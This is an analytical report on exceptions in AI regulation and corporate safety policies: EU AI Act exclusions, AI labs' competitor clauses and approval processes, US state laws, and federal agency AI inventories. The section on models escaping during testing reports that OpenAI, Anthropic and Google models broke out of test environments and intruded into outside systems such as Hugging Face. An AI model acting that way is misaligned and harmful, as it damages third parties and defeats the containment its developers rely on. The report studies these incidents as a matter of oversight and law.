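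Other high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin can continue without complying until somebody significantly changes their design. The 2026 amendment clarified that this covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one face-matching camera in November 2027, just before the rules for such systems begin, it can sell a thousand identical ones to a border agency in 2029 without complying. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so the agency's cameras would eventually have to comply. A private employer's hiring software has no such deadline and could stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The provider will usually be the first to decide whether a change is significant, and it has a reason to postpone improvements that would make the rules apply.

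The table compares the main exits.

| Exit | Who decides first | Who can review it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security, Article 2(3) | The agency or its contractor | No reviewer named in the Act; courts, if someone sues | Nothing |
| Urgent live face recognition, Article 5 | The police | A judge or independent authority, asked within 24 hours | Yearly combined figures |
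| Finding of no high risk, Article 6(3) | The provider | The market surveillance authority | A database entry, except for police, migration and border systems |
| Postponed conformity assessment, Article 46 | The market surveillance authority, or the police in an emergency | The authority, other member states and the Commission | Nothing required |
| Secret registration, Article 49(4) | The EU's legislators | The Commission and designated national authorities | Nothing |
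| Extra time, Article 111 | The EU's legislators | No approval needed | The dates in the law |

Several of these reviews depend on national authorities that member states were late in setting up. The EU gave this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Enforcement will depend on whether governments give the authorities adequate resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, will not fill every gap. Under the 2026 deal, national authorities keep control of policing and border uses even when a system is built on a general-purpose model that the AI Office oversees, Pisonero Hernandéz reported for Agence Europe.

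### Hungary and the missing count

Nobody has published a count of how often governments or companies rely on Article 2(3), and the Act does not require one. Investigate Europe's documents show what governments wanted the power to do, but they end before the Act took effect, so they cannot show how any government has used that power.

Hungary is the best-known case of a government testing the Act's limits on face recognition. In March 2025 its parliament gave the police grounds to ban Pride marches and extended their use of face recognition to minor offences, including attending a banned march. Civil-liberties groups argued that this violated Article 5, because joining a march is far less serious than the crimes for which the police may use live face recognition. When they wrote, the government had not invoked the Act's national-security exclusion.

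The dispute was partly about speed, because the ban covers only "real-time" identification. Short delays still count as real time, so police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. But a force that analyses its photographs the next day can argue that this is a later search. Later searches are classed as high-risk rather than banned, and the rules for them do not start until December 2027. For now, that argument could be more useful to a police force than a claim of national security.

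A claim under Article 2(3) should fail in a case like this. A peaceful march does not threaten to destabilise the structures of the state, and fining people for a minor offence is law enforcement, which Recital 24 keeps within the Act. Maggiore and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that protests could now be "freely targeted" if police have national-security concerns. But a government that made the claim anyway would not have to show it to anyone beforehand. To challenge it, marchers would have to find out about the cameras and go to court, probably long after the march.

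### Models that escape during testing

The research exclusion has caused the most trouble so far. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Without such an exclusion, a university laboratory might need a full compliance file for a model it deletes a week later. The company developing a model initially decides whether the work is still research, and it does not have to tell a regulator.

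In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

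The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of yearly turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the topics include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was the first to report that the two companies were under investigation.

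Whether the duties applied at all is disputed. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He calls it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, also quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

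Scannell's reading is the more natural one. The Act defines putting something on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose model breaks out has not supplied it to anyone. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly help the Commission either, since it seems aimed at trials a company runs on purpose. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is designed as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market.

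The Commission has stronger arguments that do not depend on the escape. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This makes sense if a company later releases the model in the EU, because the company should have been assessing its risks all along. The argument is weaker if the company never releases the model. Article 2(8) also does not protect tests on a model that is already on sale, because it covers only work done before the model goes on sale.

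In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it is used only in-house. The Commission likewise told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

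Recital 97 gives this view some support. It exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model could fail the first condition if it writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, and the second if it breaks into a platform holding customers' data. Still, a recital cannot override an article, and a company would reply that Article 2(8) protects experiments.

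Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks that judging each case separately gives companies too little legal certainty. He says that if the exclusion does cover escapes, the EU should update the Act, because the danger begins when the technology exists, even before its release.

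Lagodinsky's point shows that reading the exclusion broadly creates a bad incentive. A company could avoid the Act's duties by keeping its most dangerous model internal, where it may also have fewer safeguards than a customer product. The company would bear the cost of containing the model, but strangers such as Hugging Face's users would bear much of the harm if it escaped. This means s is low in the earlier mathematical model, and if no one reviews the research exclusion, nothing makes up for that.

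The Commission does not seem to accept that reading. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about another escape. In that incident, in May, OpenAI's models interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Act could require such a report only if it applied to at least some incidents that begin in a test.

Scannell also told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can at most impose fines. This appears to be wrong, because Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, described the same power to Soares. But withdrawal is an odd remedy for a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and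 moved on to another. Pandit suggests considering measures that would prevent the next escape, such as limiting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

By early December 2026 the Commission had reached no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and imposes a fine, the company can challenge the decision before the EU's courts, and judges would then have to decide what counts as research.

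## Exception clauses in AI companies' safety policies

Unlike an agency that exempts itself from a practice set by OMB, an AI company writes its own safety policy and can include exceptions in it. Several of the largest companies have done so by making some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do at each dangerous level of capability from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. At that level, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong case that not even a group backed by a major state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor its internal AI work, and improve its testing. The company says it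 "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

In an appendix to its safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model of the kind the appendix covers and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

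Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for, or if nobody can tell how good the rival's safeguards are. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which scenario it is in, and without clear or strong evidence it has no duty to delay. It would still "strongly consider" a pause, but it does not commit to one.

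*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI lower a safeguard it has already promised if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

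Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider competitors' models when deciding whether its own is safe enough to release, though it has no separate competitor clause. Google reasons that a release probably adds little "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what already exists, if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Google may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends if that protection matches what others give similar models, or if it decides the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the risks.

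Competitors' models can affect risk ratings under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model can reach the top tier, "critical", if its release would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack in a way that Meta cannot prevent. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model arguably does not uniquely enable it. Meta's model would still be rated "high" if it contributed substantially to the attack, and Meta would still need to reduce the risk before releasing it.

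### The argument with two companies

Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that society should care about the total risk from all developers. In its view, if one company pauses to add safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, are each about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards cost each company 30. An attacker will choose whichever model is less protected, so expected harm falls sharply only if both companies have safeguards.

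| Companies with safeguards | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| One | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If Birch has no safeguards, Ash's would prevent only 10 in harm at a cost of 30, so Ash can truthfully say that society is better off if it drops them. Birch can say the same if Ash has none. If both companies go without safeguards, the loss is 100, compared with 80 if both have them. This can happen even if both care only about society. As in the earlier model, a company that cares only about itself has even less reason to add safeguards.

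Ash and Birch could escape this trap if each promised to use safeguards as long as the other did. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an example. But if both companies wait for strong evidence about the other, neither will go first.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should prevent a race to the bottom, provided each company can see the other's safeguards. Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, both start at safety level 10, and each underestimates the other by two levels because companies keep much of their security secret. Each allows itself to drop to one level above its estimate of the other. Ash believes Birch is at 8 and moves to 9. Birch then believes Ash is at 7 and moves to 8, so Ash moves to 7. At every step, each company thinks it is the more careful one. OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts and announce the change makes such mistakes less likely,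 but OpenAI itself decides whether it has confirmed them.

The marginal-risk argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, because each additional model that escapes human control adds to the danger, whereas an attacker needs only one badly protected model. Suppose each model causes an expected harm of 50 without safeguards and 10 with them. Ash's safeguards then prevent 40 of expected harm at a cost of 30, whatever Birch does.

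Google seems to recognise this difference. It lists other companies' models as a factor when it judges safeguards against misuse, but not when it judges safeguards for models that could automate research or undermine human control. Anthropic's appendix, by contrast, applies competitive reasoning to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic could reply that a reckless rival with such a model might soon be far ahead of everyone, a possibility that the example of Ash and Birch leaves out.

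Anthropic has also shown that a leading company can hold back on its own. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the industry must slow down, and he wants laws that would limit the pace for everyone.

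The pause weakens the claim that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible, although it is too recent to show how long a company can sustain one. A company that pauses general release can also still develop models or use them internally. Anthropic's policy allows the company to pause when the appendix does not require it, but does not require the company to continue a pause it chose to begin.

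### Internal use, insiders and limited releases

Several exceptions cover models that the public cannot yet use. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security systems, but not before further development.

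Google's staff could have access to a model that helps with cyberattacks without the safeguards that would apply to customers. Google considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. They may be sufficient today, but that conclusion relies on Google's assessment of its own employees.

Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers since an amendment in May 2025. The company's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to stop even its chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use the AI. Anthropic also exempts some trusted customers from the filters that block dangerous requests. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have good reason to ask questions about viruses that a filter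 would block, but the safety of these exemptions depends on how well the company vets those customers.

Companies also make exceptions for limited releases. Google may skip its full test for dangerous capabilities when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if an internal body considers the remaining risk acceptable. Meta can try a model on a limited percentage of its users before general release. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta must first do a preliminary assessment and must fix any materially higher risk it finds. But Meta sets no maximum percentage, and 1% of a product with a billion users is ten million people. Meta publishes its report on the trial only with the full release.

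Anthropic reports on risks every three to six months. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when its staff start using the model.

Some policies exclude certain risks from the start. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objects that OpenAI's policy covers only specific dangers the company can name and measure. Meta's policy is similarly narrow and leaves harms that develop gradually, or that people could cause without general-purpose AI, to the company's other safety processes. These limits make testing practical, but they exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

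Meta's security rules contain an odd commercial exception that applies only to the models whose theft would be worst. The company must start stronger protections against theft for "high" risk models, but for the more dangerous "critical" models it must restrict access only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta may well intend to protect critical models more strictly despite this wording.

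### Who approves an exception

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and may proceed. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Staff can instead report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member.

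A stricter process applies if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and marginal-risk reasoning plays "a major role" in its decision to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic set up the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect some of the directors. This is the strongest check in any of the four policies, because people who would not profit from a release can block it. However, the chief executive and the officer write the justification, so they have considerable influence over whether marginal-risk reasoning appears to play a major role.

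The trust has less power over the policy itself. The board approves amendments "in consultation with" the trust, so it could remove the trust's veto without the trust's consent. Trustees could object publicly or use their influence over the choice of directors, but the policy gives them no power to block the amendment.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The advisers work for the company that wants to release the model, so the board is the more independent check, but it has to intervene to stop a release. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board and the trust must approve any release that depends on marginal risk before it goes ahead.

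*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes its attention to AI that acts against its developer's wishes during internal use, but objects that OpenAI says little about how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. A board has trouble overruling a decision if the policy sets no clear standard for making it.

Google leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who belongs to it. Its members may be independent of the product teams, but outsiders cannot check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgment.

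Meta names its decision-makers, but they are not independent of each other, because the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer. One passage of Meta's policy allows either of them to approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The same two officials assign the initial risk rating.

Meta (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high" threshold before safeguards. It released the model in July 2026 after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The decision followed the process as intended, and Meta published its reasons. But Meta assessed both the risk and the safeguards itself, and its framework does not give anyone outside the company the power to challenge that assessment before a release.

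The table compares the main exceptions.

| Exception | Who may use it | Who advises | Who can veto it | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release justified largely by marginal risk | Chief executive and safety officer | Internal experts, sometimes outsiders | Board and trust | In the risk report, with redactions |
| Anthropic: departure from safeguards in a risk report | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Usually in the next report, three to six months later |
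| OpenAI: competitor clause | Chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Board, by reversing the decision | When OpenAI makes the adjustment |
| Google: marginal risk or weaker security | Unnamed governance function | Experts, as needed | No separate body named | No duty to announce it |
| Google: no full test for a small release | Unnamed governance function | Not specified | No separate body named | No duty to announce it |
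| Meta: trial on some users | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | With the full release |
| Meta: release after safeguards | Chief AI Officer or risk director | Research, product and review teams | No separate body named | In a report around the time of release |

Every policy that METR compared, including xAI's Risk Management Framework, also allows amendments. Anthropic must publish an amended policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Google says only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review a new version.

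### Deciding when a promise applies

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example of normal progress, developers use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

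In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76 instead of 81. No company can measure AI progress that precisely, so deciding whether the speedup had reached a factor of two required judgment.

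METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could say whether the redactions affected its findings. Since April 2026 the trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient one.

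On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future progress.

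The appendix can apply to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the forecast may be enough to trigger the promises. Anthropic would then have to delay only if it had clear evidence that its rivals were far behind, or strong evidence that they were all careful. Anthropic said in November that it was still evaluating the implications. The public cannot easily check its answer because the company has redacted some of its forecasts, saying the information could speed up other developers.

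### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must review its safety framework every year. It may rewrite the framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If it breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance.

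A company can avoid the penalty for violating its framework by changing the framework before it releases a model. It does not have to tell the public before the change takes effect. Using an exception already in the framework is not a violation either. The law may also encourage vague drafting, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

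| Rule | May a company rewrite its policy? | What notice must it give? | What if it breaks the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes | Publication and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Yes | Publication and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
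| EU code of practice | Yes, if it records how and why | The new version to the AI Office within five business days | No penalty under the code, but fines for breaching the Act |

The policy that a law enforces may not be the one a company is best known for. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles the requirements of California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework covering SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, which it said includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy may not have violated SB 53, unless it also made a misleading statement about its compliance.

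The penalties also differ greatly in size. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion would lose €100 million by delaying a model. California's maximum penalty for a single violation would be about 1% of that loss, so it would not deter the company even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be €600 million. If the company expected the full fine when caught, delay would be cheaper as long as the chance of detection was above one in six.

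The AI Act's duties on serious risks apply whatever a company's own policy says, so they are harder to escape by amending that policy. If a company weakened its safeguards under a competitor clause, the AI Office could still find that it had broken the law, even though it had followed its own policy.

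## Official counts from US agencies: how often each exit is used

The AI inventories that US agencies publish every year are the best available evidence of how often agencies use each exit. Waivers are very rare. Agencies far more often got extra time from OMB or decided that a system was not high-impact.

### How agencies make the inventories

In December 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to list their AI, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Each entry describes one use of AI, so the same software can appear several times. Agencies answer a questionnaire from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and post the results on their own websites, and OMB combines them into one public file.

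Many systems do not appear in that file. Besides the defense and intelligence exclusions described earlier, OMB leaves out most basic or applied research. Agencies may also report twenty everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings or generating code, as a group unless a particular use is high-impact. Some agencies have not published an inventory. The Small Business Administration used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans as early as 2021, but FedScoop reports that it posted its first inventory only in spring 2026.

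GAO judged the 2023 and 2024 data reliable enough for a general overview of the number and type of uses, but it did not test whether agencies had classified their systems correctly.

Sources cite two totals for federal AI uses in 2024 because four agencies reported late. On 17 December, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, with 227 flagged as rights- or safety-impacting, the risk categories that preceded "high-impact". By 23 January 2025, OMB had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, with 351 flagged. Justice added 240 uses, Transportation 66, Education 54 and the National Credit Union Administration 16. All 124 additional flagged uses came from Justice.

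### Extensions in 2024

OMB granted extensions for 206 of the first 227 flagged uses, or 91%, according to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB considered the agencies' explanations and plans, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

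The 91% excludes the Justice Department, which reported its flagged uses later. If Justice received no extensions, 59% of all 351 flagged uses had one. If Justice received an extension for every flagged use, the share was 94%.

A system with an extension could still have safeguards, because an agency could need an extension for a single missing practice. By the same month, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to *AI in Action* by Clare Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer. So at most 45 of the 227 uses lacked an impact assessment and at most 68 lacked an independent evaluation. Even if these two groups did not overlap, at least 93 of the 206 uses with extensions (206 − 45 − 68) had both. Agencies had to apply for extensions by mid-October, so some had probably finished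 the work by the time they filed their inventories in December.

Still, only 21 of the 227 uses had no extension when the deadline passed. OMB could refuse requests, but the council did not say how many OMB refused, so the published figures don't show whether it rejected weak applications or approved nearly everything.

No comparable figure exists for 2025. M-25-21 has no extension route, and OMB dropped the question about extensions from its form.

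### Fewer high-impact uses as a share, more in total

In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact. They had flagged 16% the year before. About a third of this drop comes from NASA, so not all of it is evidence that agencies were moving systems out of the category. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and classed only one of the 425 as high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports NASA's explanation that it was now including research it had previously left out. Without NASA, the high-impact share falls from 16.6% to 13.9%.

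The next table combines OMB's 2024 figures with a count of the 2025 file in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

| Agency | Flagged in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
| Energy | 3 of 79 (4%) | 29 of 340 (9%) |
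| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 (0.2%) |
| All others | 41 of 1,113 (4%) | 29 of 1,480 (2%) |
| Total | 351 of 2,133 (16%) | 445 of 3,611 (12%) |

The number of uses in the risky category grew by 94, or 27%, while total use grew by 69%. Justice, where much of the AI serves law enforcement, listed fewer high-impact uses than before, although its inventory grew by 74. The overall growth in the risky category suggests that agencies aren't moving most uses out of it, but the faster growth in total use and the drop at Justice weaken that evidence.

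### How many uses lost the designation

To find out whether agencies had reclassified the same systems, researchers had to match entries across years, which is hard because many entries have no lasting identification number and agencies often rename them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact designation and 32 (15%) lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. Eight other uses gained the designation, including some for health care billing and diagnosis.

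Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found almost the same rate with a broader method in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. They matched exact titles, then had software propose likely pairs among the remaining entries and checked the promising ones by hand. They traced 272 of the 351 flagged uses. Agencies kept 228 of these in the high-impact category and moved 44 (16%) out of it. Thirteen uses that agencies had rated as neither rights- nor safety-impacting became high-impact.

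The two results support each other, but neither covers the 79 flagged uses that Das and colleagues could not trace. The true rate of loss was 13% if all 79 kept the designation under new names, and 35% if all of them lost it or disappeared from the inventory. Some of the missing uses had probably ended rather than been exempted.

By the team's figures, the systems with the widest potential for harm were the most likely to stay, though this measure is crude. Agencies removed 14 of the 153 uses they had flagged for both rights and safety (9%), compared with 24 of the 102 flagged for rights alone (24%) and 6 of the 17 flagged for safety alone. The pattern could also come from differences between agencies, since each chose its own labels.

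### What reasons agencies gave

OMB's 2025 form added an answer for uses that are on the list of presumed high-impact cases but that the agency considers not high-impact. Agencies chose it 110 times. These are all reclassifications, but most do not seem to have moved a use out of the risky categories for the first time. Das and colleagues could trace 61 of the 110 to the year before, and 44 of those were already outside the risky categories in 2024. For these 44, the new answer disclosed a judgment that the main 2024 file did not show.

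An agency that chose this answer had to justify it. The 109 justifications contain only 69 different texts, and all 32 from Justice use the same sentence, which restates OMB's definition and adds that the system does not meet it. If Justice had counted those 32 uses as high-impact, its share in the table above would have been 46% instead of 36%. In some entries, the Department of Energy wrote that nobody had yet determined the impact, which justifies postponing the decision but not deciding that the system is low-risk.

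Agencies that moved a use straight to plain "not high-impact" did not have to give a reason. They gave no explanation for 18 of the 28 flagged uses that they classified this way, including all of those at Veterans Affairs. An official who wanted to avoid questions could therefore do so more easily by ignoring the presumption than by admitting that it applied.

When agencies explained a downgrade, they usually relied on the principal-basis test. Brookings found it in more than half of the cases where a use lost its designation. M-24-10's definition already contained the test's wording, so Brookings is only partly right to describe the test as a change made by the Trump administration. The new memorandum extended the test to the list of presumed uses, which had also covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome.

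Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision when its output informs a person. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process. That test would probably also cover many harmless tools, such as a program that sorts case files by date before an official reads them.

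None of this shows how many reclassifications were wrong. A copied justification can be true of all 32 systems, and a careful official may have reviewed a search tool and found its 2024 label too cautious. But at least one pair of entries is hard to defend. In 2025, Justice had two entries for the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and one office called it high-impact while another did not. Estimating an error rate would require examining how officials use a sample of the reclassified systems, and the inventories don't give enough detail for that.

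The next inventory may also list fewer high-impact uses because of advice that OPM gave agencies in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants, or to check quality before a job offer, probably falls outside the high-impact category. If agencies follow the advice, the count could fall even if they use more AI in hiring.

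### Almost no waivers

Around 3 April 2026, when agencies' waiver summaries were due, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most agencies' inventories did not mention waivers, and a few described waivers as a possibility but had not used them. The article's only example was the Department of Energy's waiver of independent review, mentioned earlier. It covers a tool that staff at the department's Los Alamos National Laboratory use to draw lessons from searches of relevant documents.

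The Los Alamos waiver is odd because the department lists the tool as *not* high-impact, so the tool needed no waiver. The department may have first considered the tool high-impact and later changed the label, or it may have chosen to follow OMB's practices anyway. Somebody may also have picked the wrong answer to the multiple-choice question about independent review. The department's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page links to two spreadsheets but not to a separate waiver summary, which might explain the entry. Such a summary may exist elsewhere.

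The data on high-impact uses also suggest that waivers are rare. AI Analytics sorted the answers on eight safeguards for all 445 uses into "established", "in progress", "not applicable" and "not stated". For every safeguard, the four counts add up to 445, so the file records no waivers for high-impact uses unless the site placed them under one of those headings. Waivers seem to have been rare under the previous memorandum too. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, had issued none when it published its *AI compliance plan* (2025).

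Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach, and that they could indicate how risk management "is really going". But no news of a second waiver from OMB's practices appears to have emerged by early December 2026. These counts would not include any waiver that Homeland Security grants only from its own rules, under the clause Wilkinson reported.

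This pattern is consistent with officials avoiding the exit with the most paperwork. It would look the same if nearly every high-impact system could meet the requirements, or if agencies failed to meet them without asking for a waiver. The answers about safeguards only slightly help to distinguish these explanations.

### Missing answers and missing safeguards

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics reports that information on each safeguard was missing for about 71% of uses, but it counts all 445 high-impact uses, and agencies had to answer only for those in full deployment. Percentages in Das and colleagues' paper imply that 227 high-impact uses were deployed (coincidentally, the first count of flagged uses in 2024 was also 227). Agencies answered the question on testing for 127 high-impact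 uses, so they left it blank for at least 100 of the 227 deployed uses, or 44%.

Brookings' figure is so much higher probably because it includes safeguards that agencies described as still in progress. Agencies gave that answer more often than they reported a finished safeguard:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 |
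| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 |

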